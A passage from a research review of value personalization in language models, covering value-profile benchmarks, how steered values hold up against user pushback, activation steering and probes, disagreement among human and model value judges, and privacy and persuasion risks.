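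With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. This suggests that models have trouble finding what matters in a long profile, but the benchmark's design also contributes to the gap. The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly when given just the relevant statements, so near-perfect scores in that condition are weak evidence of how models would do on questions in general.

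Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a much smaller benefit from selecting values. Their full profile contained only nineteen values, already sorted into priority levels, making it easier to use than 200 separate statements.

When one answer fit the user's values and the other fit the user's preferred style, all six models favored style, by an average of 33 percentage points. The preference remained when the profile contained equal numbers of statements about values and style. A developer who trained on these choices might get a model that uses the right tone for a religious user but gives secular advice. Step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by about 5 to 6 points when the task involved values, but it didn't help every model.

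### When the user pushes the other way

A profile set at the start of a conversation has to last throughout it. Kim and colleagues instructed two models once about benevolence, then asked 100 more questions. The effect gradually faded toward neutral, slightly faster when the instruction was to reject benevolence.

Users may also argue for values that differ from those in the model's instructions. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, simulated this with ten scenarios. Five set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power. Both pairs are opposites on Schwartz's circle. A language model played the user for ten turns, pushing toward one value, while the researchers steered the assistant toward the same value or the opposing one. In three models, they compared ordinary system prompts, prompts with reminders, and activation steering at either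 a fixed or an adjustable strength.

A linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, estimates how strongly the conversation expresses each of the ten values. The score for a turn is the estimate for one value minus the estimate for its opposite, after both are put on a common scale.

Without steering, the assistants usually favored universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the user and assistant pushed for opposing values, the value the assistant already favored prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which side pushed for it. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines which value prevails.

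Simple addition could produce the same result. Suppose a model favors self-direction by 0.5 without steering, and the user and the instructions each push the score by 0.8 in opposite directions. The pushes cancel and the score stays at 0.5. The 39 cases therefore show that usually neither side overcame the bias, but not that the bias resisted steering. The change from the unsteered score would better measure each side's influence.

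Averages also hid large changes during the conversations. With a system prompt favoring self-direction and a user favoring security, Qwen3-14B started at 2.10 and fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn. The drop may reflect pressure from the simulated user more than a fading instruction, because the first user message was always the same and the user began to push only in the second turn. Scores also fell by 0.87 over the conversation without any steering. In another case, the system prompt and the user both favored power, yet Llama-3.1-8B drifted back to universalism by the seventh turn.

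Activation steering drifted less in that direction but often made the text incoherent. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward security at a fixed strength lowered a coherence score from about 93 to 28 out of 100 as the model repeated itself in loops. Repetitive text will tend to keep the same probe score from turn to turn, which may explain some of the apparent stability. The adjustable version damaged coherence less, perhaps only because it multiplies the steering strength by a number between 0 and 1 and so always steers more weakly than the fixed version.

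The difference score is also a limited test of the circle, because a rise of 1 could mean that self-direction rose, that security fell, or both. Reporting the two estimates separately would show whether opposing values trade off within a conversation.

### Models as judges of values

Most of these results depend on a model's judgment of which values a text expresses, and people don't agree on this. In *Whose Values?* (2025), Ziv Epstein and colleagues had people rate the 19 values in social media posts. Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, and one person's ratings correlated at 0.26 with the average of everyone else's. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, dominance and both kinds of security, how much raters cared about the value predicted whether they saw it in a post.

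A model can therefore agree with the average person's reading of an answer more closely than individuals do and still misjudge how a particular user reads it. That user's reading arguably matters most for personalization.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh report a correlation of 0.48 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and human ones. This figure isn't comparable with 0.20, because half of the values that participants rated were irrelevant to the dilemma. People and the model can agree that an irrelevant value is weaker than a relevant one without agreeing on finer differences. The profile match depends on the order of the relevant values within one answer, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't report agreement on that order.

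The comparison method in *VALUEFLOW* did better on an easier task, judging which of two texts expressed a value more strongly. People and the automatic scores agreed 85% of the time. The two texts were an average of 2.8 points apart on the 20-point scale when people and the scores disagreed, and 6.4 points apart when they agreed. The method is thus better at telling support from opposition than at telling "slightly values" from "strongly values".

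The linear probe is the least tested of these instruments. Liscio and colleagues report that its scores have a correlation of about 0.65 with the labels in existing text collections, but they didn't compare its scores for conversations with human judgments. They also built the steering vectors from those collections, so the probe may respond to features of the texts that have little to do with values.

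A judge's errors can also produce a pattern that resembles Schwartz's circle. Chetvergov and colleagues found that language models often mistake a value for its neighbor. If a judge reads some expressions of achievement as power, steering toward achievement will seem to raise both, even if only achievement changed. Human ratings would not fully solve this, since people may confuse neighboring values too. Researchers could estimate the error by giving the judge texts written to express only one value, then subtract the scores it gives those texts for other values from the steering results.

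### Privacy and persuasion

A value profile is sensitive personal information because it can hint at someone's religion or politics. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a system should use a profile only with informed consent that the person can withdraw, whether the profile comes from a questionnaire or the person's behavior. They didn't release their participants' profiles because the original consent didn't allow it. Ghate and colleagues add that users should be able to inspect and delete what a system stores about them.

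Less intrusive data may not be enough, since demographic facts did not improve the match in Llama-3.1-8B. Inferring values from private messages, as Koo and colleagues did with their participants' consent, avoids the questionnaire but reveals much more. Selecting values for each question could reduce the exposure, because the model that writes the answer would receive only a few values at a time. Over many questions, it would still receive much of the profile.

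Someone who wants to influence a person can use the same profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect people to find advice more persuasive when it fits their values. They see no way to remove this risk from the method, because personalization is meant to produce that fit. They recommend safeguards in deployed products, such as telling users when a system has tailored an answer to their values. Neither they nor the other teams measured whether tailored answers change anyone's mind.

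An operator could also steer an assistant to favor security in every conversation without telling its users. Liscio and colleagues warn that the fading of steering effects in their experiments doesn't protect against this, because some methods kept their direction even when a user pushed back. The operator could also repeat the instruction.
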